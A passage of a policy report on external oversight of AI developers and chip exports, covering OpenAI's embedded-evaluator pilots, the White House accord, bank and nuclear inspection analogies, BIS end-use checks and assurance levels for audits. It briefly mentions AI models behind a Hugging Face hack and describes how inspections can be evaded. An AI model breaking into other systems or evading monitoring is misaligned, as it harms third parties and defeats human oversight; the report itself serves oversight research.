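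OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts them but is not on the approved list. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argues that conversations with employees show evaluators what they have missed.

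These limits could prevent the evaluators from getting the kind of private tip that exposed the hidden children at the Earby mill. An OpenAI employee cannot privately report something embarrassing if the evaluator must first tell the company.

Employees may have another reason to keep quiet. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the hack. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. Even if OpenAI was right to fire them, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

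All three have criticised the new agreements. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. The three may resent their former employer, but they also saw from the inside how it treated evaluators.

### Who approves, pays and publishes

OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI supplies computing power, equipment and a place to work. METR's policy is also to refuse payment from AI companies for evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models.

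Refusing payment removes the most obvious incentive to please the company, an incentive that did much harm among Gujarat's pollution auditors. But the evaluator still depends on the company's goodwill for access. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a longer assessment with broader access, and OpenAI can decide whether that happens.

According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Thezvi thinks Goodfire's work looks much like a contract for OpenAI. The work could still make models safer, but the public shouldn't treat it as an audit.

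The evaluators can publish their own conclusions, but OpenAI has some control over the evidence. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Transluce can report which requests OpenAI turned down and whether redactions affected its conclusions. This is an improvement on the summer, when METR and Redwood couldn't disclose redactions at all. A reader who knows something is missing can at least discount a reassuring conclusion.

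The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to get around. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will see only those about released models. One of the two models behind the Hugging Face hack had not been released. If Transluce found a similar danger in an unreleased model, it could warn the committee but not the companies that the model might attack.

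### How good are OpenAI's reasons?

OpenAI has some good reasons for caution. CNA notes that AI companies fear evaluators could take their secrets to rivals, and METR works with several AI companies. Each person with access to unreleased models or training code also gives thieves and foreign spies another way to reach them. OpenAI can reasonably check evaluators' backgrounds, keep their devices on site and remove trade secrets from public reports.

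These concerns do less to justify the narrow scope. If OpenAI trusts an evaluator with records of its largest training run, it could probably also trust them with records of a second run or an employee's account of a skipped test. If secrecy were the only concern, OpenAI could allow broader access and set strict rules on what information evaluators may take out or disclose.

OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen its relationships with embedded evaluators and that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluations. Evaluators have proposed some, but none are settled. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions.

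Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has more say over what its assessors examine than it would in an independent investigation. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but some of the evaluators have similar complaints. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. It needs OpenAI's cooperation for the rest of the pilot, so it had good reason not to complain.

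None of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out. This is the most serious gap, because the evaluators could all do excellent work without anyone finding out whether staff skipped a required safety check. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, giving the Hugging Face hack as an example, but its first assignment is a training run.

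### The White House accord

OpenAI also presents its agreements as part of a national promise, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of checks they agreed to:

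1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts on them.

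As written, this design is sensible because it covers both finding a fault and fixing it. It also gives the outside evaluator a broader task than OpenAI's agreements do, since assessing whether a company's controls work as intended would require looking well beyond one training run.

But the accord does not legally oblige companies to keep their word, Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its text leaves open turning the steps into law later, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). For now, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat a broken public promise as deceptive, as it did with Facebook's privacy promises, but it would have to prove its case.

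The signatories have since agreed on dates with a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company must hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by then.

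These deadlines are easy to check, but meeting them doesn't show that the work is good. Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet looked at anything. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai, who runs a firm that sells AI assessments, calls the deal's loophole "giant" and asks who will audit the auditors. She has a commercial interest in the answer, but the Gujarat experiment also needed back-checks on its auditors' work.

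### What a bank examiner can demand

Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, government officials who work for long periods at a large bank. The comparison fits their daily work fairly well, because both groups can follow a company between formal reviews, learn how it really makes decisions and notice when a policy doesn't match practice.

The legal difference is much larger. US law lets examiners of national banks look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. If they find unsafe practices, their agency can order the bank to stop, impose fines and in some cases remove executives. METR's staff have none of these powers. Anthropic admitted them voluntarily, and no law in force requires it to let them stay.

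Unlike bank examiners, METR can publish a critical report that Anthropic dislikes. Bank regulators keep their ratings of individual banks confidential, partly because a bad rating could start a run. The threat of publication would probably work less well against a company with little reputation for safety to lose, and such a company is also less likely to invite METR in.

Research on banks suggests that close supervision reduces risk. Federal Reserve examiners spend more time on the largest banks in each of the Fed's regional districts, so a bank can get more attention than a similar bank elsewhere simply because the other banks in its district are smaller. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, 2020) compares such banks and finds that those with more attention had less risky loans and suffered less in downturns, without growing more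 slowly or earning lower profits.

John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche studied a sudden weakening of supervision in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021). In 1983 a regional supervisor of American savings institutions moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff left instead of moving. The institutions it oversaw then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and more of them failed. The move was unrelated to their earlier riskiness, so the loss of examiners is a likely cause.

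Both studies concern supervisors backed by the power to punish. They support having people watch a company closely, but can't show that watching would have the same effect without that power. They also measured losses and failures across many banks, but researchers have no comparable figures for the handful of AI developers.

### Thirty-one open findings at Silicon Valley Bank

Even supervisors with legal power may not use it. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023 after customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. The Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision, led by its vice chair Michael Barr, reported that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers.

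Examiners had identified some of the right problems. In late 2021 they criticised how the bank planned for a shortage of cash, a problem that became critical in the run about 16 months later. In 2022 they lowered their rating of its management. They then began work on an agreement that would have required the bank to improve, but the bank failed before they finished it.

Barr's review concluded that supervisors didn't grasp how vulnerable the bank became as it grew and didn't push it hard enough to fix its problems. Some staff described pressure to gather more evidence before acting and to reduce the burden on banks. Barr took office only in 2022 and partly blamed his predecessors' policies, so he had some interest in this explanation. But the open findings and the unfinished agreement don't depend on his interpretation.

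The regime had worked as far as the fourth of the six stages from rule to changed conduct, then stalled at the fifth. Embedded evaluation could easily stall there too. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI over access or redactions, it can complain to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. If it finds a dangerous model, it can warn the committee but can't order a delay in the model's release. A developer that releases new models every few months may also have replaced the model by the time the committee acts.

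METR and Anthropic could deal with this by setting a deadline for each repair and letting METR test it afterwards. METR could then publish the number of overdue repairs without revealing how any safeguard works. Silicon Valley Bank's customers had no such count because supervisors' findings were confidential.

### Inspectors who live near the reactor

American nuclear power is a closer model for employee-like access. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long stationed at least two resident inspectors at each plant. Under its rules, the operator must immediately give them the same access as regular employees, subject only to identification and the usual security and safety precautions. Plant staff must not announce an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks them to. Massey's managers broke a similar rule at Upper Big Branch. At OpenAI in the summer, company staff accompanied the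 evaluators.

An inspector who spends years among the same engineers may start to see the plant as they do. Regulators call this capture, and it can happen without bribery. The NRC has limited each inspector's time at one plant to seven years to guard against it. That is enough time to learn the plant, but the agency still loses some of that knowledge when an inspector leaves.

Rotation doesn't prevent every failure of judgement. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold in the pressure. In a 2004 report, GAO found that NRC staff had known about signs of the leak, such as rust and acid deposits, but hadn't recognised their importance. The inspectors had all the access they needed, but they considered the plant a good performer, and that made the warning signs look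 less serious, as a good reputation had with the Nimrod.

The OpenAI pilots for which evaluators have given dates last between six weeks and four months. That leaves evaluators little time to become too friendly with the engineers, but it may also be too little time to understand the systems. The prospect of a job at an AI company probably poses a greater risk of capture, because these companies hire from the same small group of researchers and can pay far more than a nonprofit. Senior bank examiners have to wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

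A strict rotation rule would be hard to apply to AI because so few groups are qualified. The NRC can replace an inspector with another from its own staff. If METR had to leave Anthropic after a few years, the most obvious replacements would include Apollo and Transluce, which are already working at OpenAI. Rotating individual evaluators would be easier, provided METR rather than Anthropic chose who came next.

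## Do checks on chip buyers and cloud customers work?

Advanced chips are easier to inspect than AI models because one officer can count them and another can check the count. The United States restricts who may buy them, mainly to limit China's access to computing power. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces these limits and sends officers abroad to check whether exported goods are where they should be. The department's internal watchdog has audited these visits twice, so their weaknesses are unusually well documented.

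### From licence to watch list

BIS follows much the same steps for chips as for other sensitive exports:

1. An exporter that needs a licence applies to BIS.
2. The buyer states who will use the goods, where and for what, and the exporter passes this on.
3. BIS specialists search shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky deals, and pick the buyers to visit.
4. BIS notifies the buyer, the foreign government or both. An officer then visits the buyer to look for the goods and ask how the buyer uses them.
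5. The officer recommends a rating, and a supervisor makes the final decision. "Favourable" means the buyer is following the rules, and "unfavourable" means there are signs of a breach. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't finish the check, perhaps because the buyer refused to cooperate or had no office at the address.
6. After either of the two bad ratings, specialists must put the buyer on an internal watch list, so that later licence applications get closer screening. An unfavourable rating should also open an investigative lead. An unverified one can put the buyer on a public list of companies that BIS couldn't vouch for.

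The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 of these end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before shipment. The other 97% could show that goods were missing but couldn't recover them. Officers stationed abroad did about 88% of the checks. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said in June 2025 that there were 12 such officers, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). That would be about 135 checks per officer.

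Advance notice of an inspection gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare, as it did for Lancashire's mill-owners. Unlike the village roads in Olken's audits, servers can be moved, so a visit shows only where they are that day.

### What the auditors found in the files

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026) examined checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023 on goods at risk of diversion to Russia and Belarus. The goods included many kinds of electronics and machinery, so the results don't describe AI chips alone. But the specialists who chose the checks also had to keep up with the rules on AI chips, and they learned of the October 2022 controls by email.

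| Fiscal year | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 502 |
| Both years | 544 | 38 | 94 | 676 |

The number of checks nearly tripled in the second year, and the share with an unfavourable rating rose from about 1% to 7%. BIS may have become better at choosing whom to visit, or more buyers may have started diverting goods as sanctions took hold. Across all its work, BIS checked less than 1% of exported items a year.

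Eight specialists chose the Russia and Belarus checks, mostly by searching millions of shipping records by hand, which a senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". One specialist looked back 12 months for suspicious deals, another up to five years. Most didn't know about or didn't use BIS's guidelines on which deals were risky, and they kept no record of why they had picked each shipment. So BIS couldn't tell whether its few visits went to the worst risks. This matters because the experiments in Gujarat suggest that good targeting is more important than the number of visits.

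The auditors then reviewed 157 files. Supporting records such as invoices, shipping documents or photographs were missing from the case system in 111 of them. When the auditors asked, specialists found more documents for 79 of these. For seven checks they found nothing, not even the officer's report of the visit. Supervisors sometimes decided the final rating without seeing the evidence the officer collected.

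Follow-up was also inconsistent. Of the 94 unverified buyers, BIS never put 15 on the watch list and added 19 only after the auditors asked about them. BIS told the auditors that listing a buyer should take days, but one listing took 706 days. Seven of the 38 unfavourable checks produced no investigative lead. In one case, a company that was supposed to be receiving goods in Hong Kong ignored the request for a check and had no premises there. The officer recommended it for the public list, but nobody nominated it, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

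These failures are more worrying than missing invoices, because a buyer that blocks an inspection should face worse consequences than one that allows it. If an unverified rating has no consequences, a buyer with something to hide is best off not answering.

The auditors reviewed all 132 checks with bad ratings but only 25 of the 544 with favourable ratings, and they chose those 25 by judgement rather than at random. The figure of 111 out of 157 therefore can't be applied to all checks. The auditors also worked from files and interviews, and describe no repeat visits to buyers. Nobody knows how many of the favourable ratings were wrong, and only rechecking favourable cases could establish the number. To take invented figures, if a tenth of the buyers BIS visits were diverting goods and officers noticed half the time, about 5% of favourable ratings, or some 29 of the 544, would be wrong.

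### Guides that covered only data entry

BIS already knew about much of this. In 2020 the same watchdog found that specialists used different methods to select checks, that some checks didn't meet the bureau's own criteria, and that others had stayed open for years because no supervisor had given a final rating. It asked BIS to write procedures for selecting and reviewing checks, and to make sure the selection matched its priorities.

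BIS agreed and wrote guides. In a 2026 audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that the guides explained only how to enter data in the case system. They didn't help specialists find risky shipments or require anyone to record how they had chosen a shipment. Supervisors said they reviewed entries for accuracy, but didn't mention checking whether the visits were worth making.

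This is paper compliance by an inspectorate. BIS had a document to show in response to the recommendation, but its specialists kept choosing checks as before. Nothing suggests that anyone meant to deceive the auditors. A guide to filling in a form is quicker to write and harder to dispute than a rule for choosing targets, which would have forced managers to decide which risks to ignore. BIS was also short of staff when sanctions on Russia multiplied its work in 2022, and it blamed the late watch-list entries on that workload.

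### BIS's objections

BIS accepted four of the six new recommendations. It refused to commission a cost study of automated tools because it was already introducing them as funding allowed, and the auditors accepted this as sufficient. The main dispute was over whether BIS should work out how many high-risk shipments it needs to check. BIS argued that an "arbitrary number" would push officers to rush their visits to meet a target. The auditors replied that BIS already sets targets for end-use checks in its annual plan, and that a small staff needs a systematic way to choose which shipments to check even more than a large one does.

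BIS has a point about quotas, since officers who must complete a set number of visits will avoid the difficult ones. But the auditors asked for an estimate of how much checking the risk requires, which could help BIS support its request to Congress for more officers.

It also objected to the comparison with all exports, because it has no power over most of them, such as farm products. That criticism is fair, since the 1% figure shows that checks are rare but is a poor measure of how often BIS visits the buyers of sensitive goods.

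Its last argument was that the checks worked because almost 20% of those in Russia and Belarus had ended in a rating other than favourable. But only 6% were unfavourable. The other 14% were unverified, meaning the officer had failed to establish whether the buyer could be trusted. The unverified checks identified buyers who deserved suspicion, but gave protection only if BIS then acted on the results.

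### More officers, larger penalties

Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told a House committee in July that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had 25 enforcement officials overseas, about twice as many as a year earlier. He asked for 65. The request would also expand the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669 and raise its budget from $122 million to $301 million. He said its current resources were "spread too thin". A year earlier, the bureau's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) reported an average of 26 cases and 19 leads per enforcement officer.

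The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has reason to stress its shortages when it wants money, but outsiders broadly agree that it has gaps. A proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) noted that dozens of countries had no assigned export control officer in 2025. GAO found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024 without any long-term plan for how many staff it needed.

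Staff losses elsewhere may have offset some of the growth. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that the Commerce Department had lost about 20% of its staff. She did not have a figure for BIS and asked for one. She also complained that BIS had added no companies to the Entity List, its main blacklist of foreign buyers, since October 2025, and cited press reports that it had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks. Warren is a Democrat criticising a Republican administration, but her claim about additions to the list is easy to check because the list is public. If the press reports are right, officials identified risky buyers but no further action followed, as with the unverified buyers in the audit.

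Penalties have grown much faster than staff. BIS counts $324 million in fines and other penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. In February 2026 it imposed the legal maximum of $252 million on Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories. Kessler told Congress that companies used to treat export penalties as a cost of doing business.

In the largest chip case so far, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers made by the American company Super Micro to China through companies in Southeast Asia. One defendant, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board. The three defendants face up to 20 years in prison if convicted, which no company can treat as a business expense. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) count 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations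 under the current administration.

These cases show that the rules are enforced, but they are weak evidence that end-use checks work. If the charges are true, billions of dollars' worth of servers had left before anyone was arrested. More indictments could mean more smuggling, better detection or both.

### A visit to Megaspeed

The US government has described one chip investigation that included an end-use check. BIS's monitoring detected suspicious activity at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, and the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025, the department asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

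Some of this worked well. BIS found a lead without waiting for a complaint, got records from the seller as well as the buyer, and brought local police. Nvidia stopped selling within about a month of the request for records, so questioning the supplier may have had as much effect as the visit.

In mid-November 2026, 17 months after the visit, the two departments were still referring to criminal conduct that "may have occurred". Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Megaspeed says it cooperated with the inspections. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census is sensible, but Megaspeed chose the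 firm that will lead it while under investigation itself.

Even a perfect count of the chips would not show who is using them, which may matter most. Cantwell also cited reports that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance had trained AI models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. An officer could find every chip in its rack and give a favourable rating while a company in China used all of them over the internet.

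### Who verifies the terms for chips sold to China

The United States now allows some advanced chips to go to China directly. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, BIS considers licences for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case. Previously it presumed that it would refuse. The exporter must certify that the sale meets a list of conditions, the most important of which are these:

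| Condition | Who vouches for it | Independent test before export |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are no more powerful than stated | Exporter | A US laboratory tests a sample from each shipment |
| US customers don't have to wait, and China gets at most half as much computing power from that chip as they do | Exporter, with sales data | None required |
| No military or weapons use | Exporter | None required |
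| The buyer keeps banned users from reaching the chips remotely | Buyer, through the exporter | None required |
| The buyer's site is physically secure | Exporter | None required |

The laboratory test is well designed in some ways. The laboratory picks its own sample and can't have a financial stake in the deal apart from its fee, and BIS can disqualify it at any time. But the exporter chooses the laboratory, just as the polluting plants in Gujarat chose their auditors, and the rule doesn't require a second laboratory to repeat any of the tests.

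The test also covers a chip's speed, which is the easiest thing to check. Nvidia's customers would soon notice if the stated speed were wrong, and anyone with the right equipment can measure it. The controls exist to limit who uses the chips, but no one outside the deal is required to check this after the chips reach China.

BIS promises to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications, using "any methods it deems appropriate". The rule sets no minimum number of visits, so BIS could visit every buyer or just reread the same papers. It expected only about 100 extra applications a year, few enough to visit every buyer. But BIS arranges visits with foreign governments, so it would need China's cooperation.

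### Renting chips instead of buying them

A cloud customer rents time on chips in someone else's data centre without receiving the chips. For years this put the customer largely outside the export rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS had advised that a company providing computing capacity wasn't shipping anything to the user. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could apparently rent them, and data centres in Southeast Asia grew to serve these companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

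The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This is fairly low, since 750 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need roughly ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which California's law on frontier developers applies.

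The rule also covers chips that data centres already own. A data centre that starts serving such customers on this scale needs a licence, and those that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Separately, most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now require a licence, unless the buyer is American-owned.

A rule that applies only when the exporter "knows" something gives the exporter a reason not to ask. BIS has tried to prevent this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns them directly or indirectly. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping.

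This arrangement could easily become paper compliance. The customer describes its owners to the data centre, the data centre describes its customers to the exporter, and the exporter files the answer in case BIS asks. All three make money if the deal goes ahead. The records would be much more useful if BIS compared some of them with company registers, payments and the data centre's usage logs. Such comparisons are slower and more specialised than counting servers, and the same 25 officials abroad would probably have to do much of the work.

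The rule may not survive in its present form either. BIS had earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new legal powers to control remote access, and in November WilmerHale still described the bill as proposed. A data centre could use that history to challenge the rule in court. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already banned such rentals, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls that position contestable. It is hard to accuse companies of ignoring the ban, because the government's own advice seemed to say there wasn't one.

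### Where cloud providers have no duty

The new rule leaves large gaps. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes it as covering data centres outside the United States, so a Chinese company that rents chips in the United States appears to fall outside it. The rule doesn't restrict customers from most other countries, whatever they are training. It also removed an earlier export control on the weights of advanced models, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes.

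American cloud providers have no general federal duty to verify who their customers are, although sanctions law forbids them to deal with certain people and companies. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring them to identify their foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department doesn't appear to have finalized either requirement. The reporting requirement rested partly on a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The same order was the basis for a second 2024 proposal, which would have required AI developers and owners of large computing clusters to report to BIS every quarter.

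No federal rule requires a cloud provider to tell the government that a customer is training a very large model. State laws such as California's put that kind of duty on the developer, but a developer that wanted to stay hidden would be the least likely to report itself.

### What a provider can see

Providers could report useful information about their customers if the law required it. They know each customer's account and payment details, how many chips it rented and for how long, so they can estimate how much computing it did. For example, 10,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% of peak speed would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of California's threshold. But a provider doesn't know what the customer has rented elsewhere, so it could miss a training run spread across several providers.

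A cloud provider usually can't tell what its customers are using its chips for. Contracts commonly keep it from looking at customers' data and code, and customers may encrypt them. Heavy, steady use of thousands of connected chips suggests that a customer is training a model, but it doesn't show what the model can do or who will receive it.

The November rule depends on this kind of knowledge in at least one place, its exemption for computing that a customer uses only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which videos or products to show people. ByteDance runs such systems and also trains AI models. A data centre that rents chips to such a company would have to take the company's word for which chips do which job, or monitor its work much more closely than cloud customers normally accept.

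Technology that reports a chip's location could help BIS find missing chips, but it wouldn't identify who is using them. Other governments may be able to supply some evidence of who is. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. An officer could compare those figures with what a data centre told its supplier. If a site claimed to have few customers but drew enough power to run all its chips day and night, the officer would have good reason to ask for the customer list.

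## Which arrangements keep inspection from becoming paperwork?

Inspection regimes fail at different points. New York City didn't know which employers its hiring law covered, the Nimrod aircraft's reviewers barely read the safety case, and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors found serious faults but didn't make the bank fix them. A regime therefore needs a safeguard at each of the six stages between setting a rule and changing conduct. Research from other industries strongly supports some of these safeguards, but most of the proposals for AI are untested.

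### Knowing whom to inspect

The first stage, making sure the rule covers the right parties, is probably the easiest to fix. A law can define its scope broadly and require every covered company to register, which requires little more than filling in a form. New York State is doing this for large AI developers, whereas New York City's hiring law required no registration. But registration can lapse if nobody enforces it, as it did among British mill-owners after 1802. For AI, officials could compare the register with chip makers' sales records.

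How much of a company an inspection covers also matters. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. A developer runs many versions of its models at once, including research models and in-house tools with broader permissions than the public product, so an auditor who tests only the public product may be testing the safest version. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover the whole company, including its computing hardware and the models it uses only in-house.

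### Private inspectors for chips

The second stage needs inspectors, and a government that can't hire enough could make companies pay for private ones. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes this for chip exports. Under the plan in Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, buyers of certain goods would have to hire an auditor accredited by BIS, the US export control agency. The auditor would visit data centres at random, check the number of servers and examine a few closely.

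Grunewald estimates that about 70 visits a month per million chips, with more frequent visits to larger sites, would give auditors a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. This would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of their purchase price. That is roughly $3,000 a visit, which seems low for trips to data centres abroad, but even ten times the cost would be only 0.05% of the chips' purchase price.

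Visits work only if the inspector can recognise a fake. In the Super Micro smuggling case, prosecutors allege that the defendants prepared for an inspection by setting up non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, advise inspectors to check the identity of everyone who meets them, make sure the machines run and look for tampered stickers. They also suggest asking buyers to return randomly chosen chips at short notice, which a buyer who has sold them can't do.

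BIS would check the auditors by accrediting them, approving their audit plans and penalising those that didn't carry out their plans. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that this would take 6 to 14 full-time staff. BIS could use these powers to catch auditors who skipped visits, but it would also have to repeat some visits, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat, to catch auditors who went but ignored what was there.

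The buyer would still be hiring its own auditor, and evidence from clothing factories suggests that this matters. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, compared four ways a global clothing brand sourced auditors to check its suppliers, and found that the brand's own auditors recorded more violations. Unlike the brand, which wanted to know about problems at its suppliers, a chip buyer may not want BIS to know about its own problems.

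### What an auditor can rule out

The third stage depends on whether an inspection can find an existing breach. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for frontier developers, each adding to the access and evidence of the one before.

| Level | Access and evidence | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months; tests of several versions of one system, some internal documents and the company's own statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
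| 2. Moderate | Months; samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, past incidents, interviews across departments; auditors repeat some of the company's tests | Carelessness, cherry-picked test results and ignored policies in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Years; full access to models, continuous monitoring, any relevant record or employee | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
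| 4. Very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident logs, tests of the hardware, rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Paper compliance can easily go undetected in a level 1 audit, because the auditor mostly takes the company's word for what it does. Level 2 is the lowest level at which auditors test whether staff follow the documents. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. OpenAI's current pilots give some evaluators enough time for level 2, but cover much less than a level 2 audit would.

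The paper's rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 0.2% of it on a $1 million audit, so cost is probably a smaller obstacle than access.

Auditors also need to be able to interview staff in private. This costs almost nothing. Interviews are less useful if a manager sits in or the company picks who takes part. The evidence for private interviews comes mostly from individual cases, such as the Upper Big Branch mine, where miners were afraid to speak up.

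### Testing whether staff understand their own work

AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, so staff can approve work that nobody there understands. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing directly whether staff understand the work. An auditor based inside the company picks a piece of research, such as a change to how a model is trained, and studies the code and records without telling the people responsible. The auditor then calls them to a meeting on too little notice for them to catch up on anything they don't understand.

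The meeting resembles a thesis defence and lasts perhaps 90 minutes. For each important aspect of the work, at least one person has to explain, without help from AI, what the team did and why. Nobody has to explain a model's behaviour beyond what the field understands.

The team can pass, pass on condition that it fixes a minor gap, or fail. If it fails, the company must pause every release that depends on that work until the auditors verify that someone understands the work. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses the authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board. Bodkin and colleagues want companies to keep the results out of performance reviews, so that staff have less reason to bluff.

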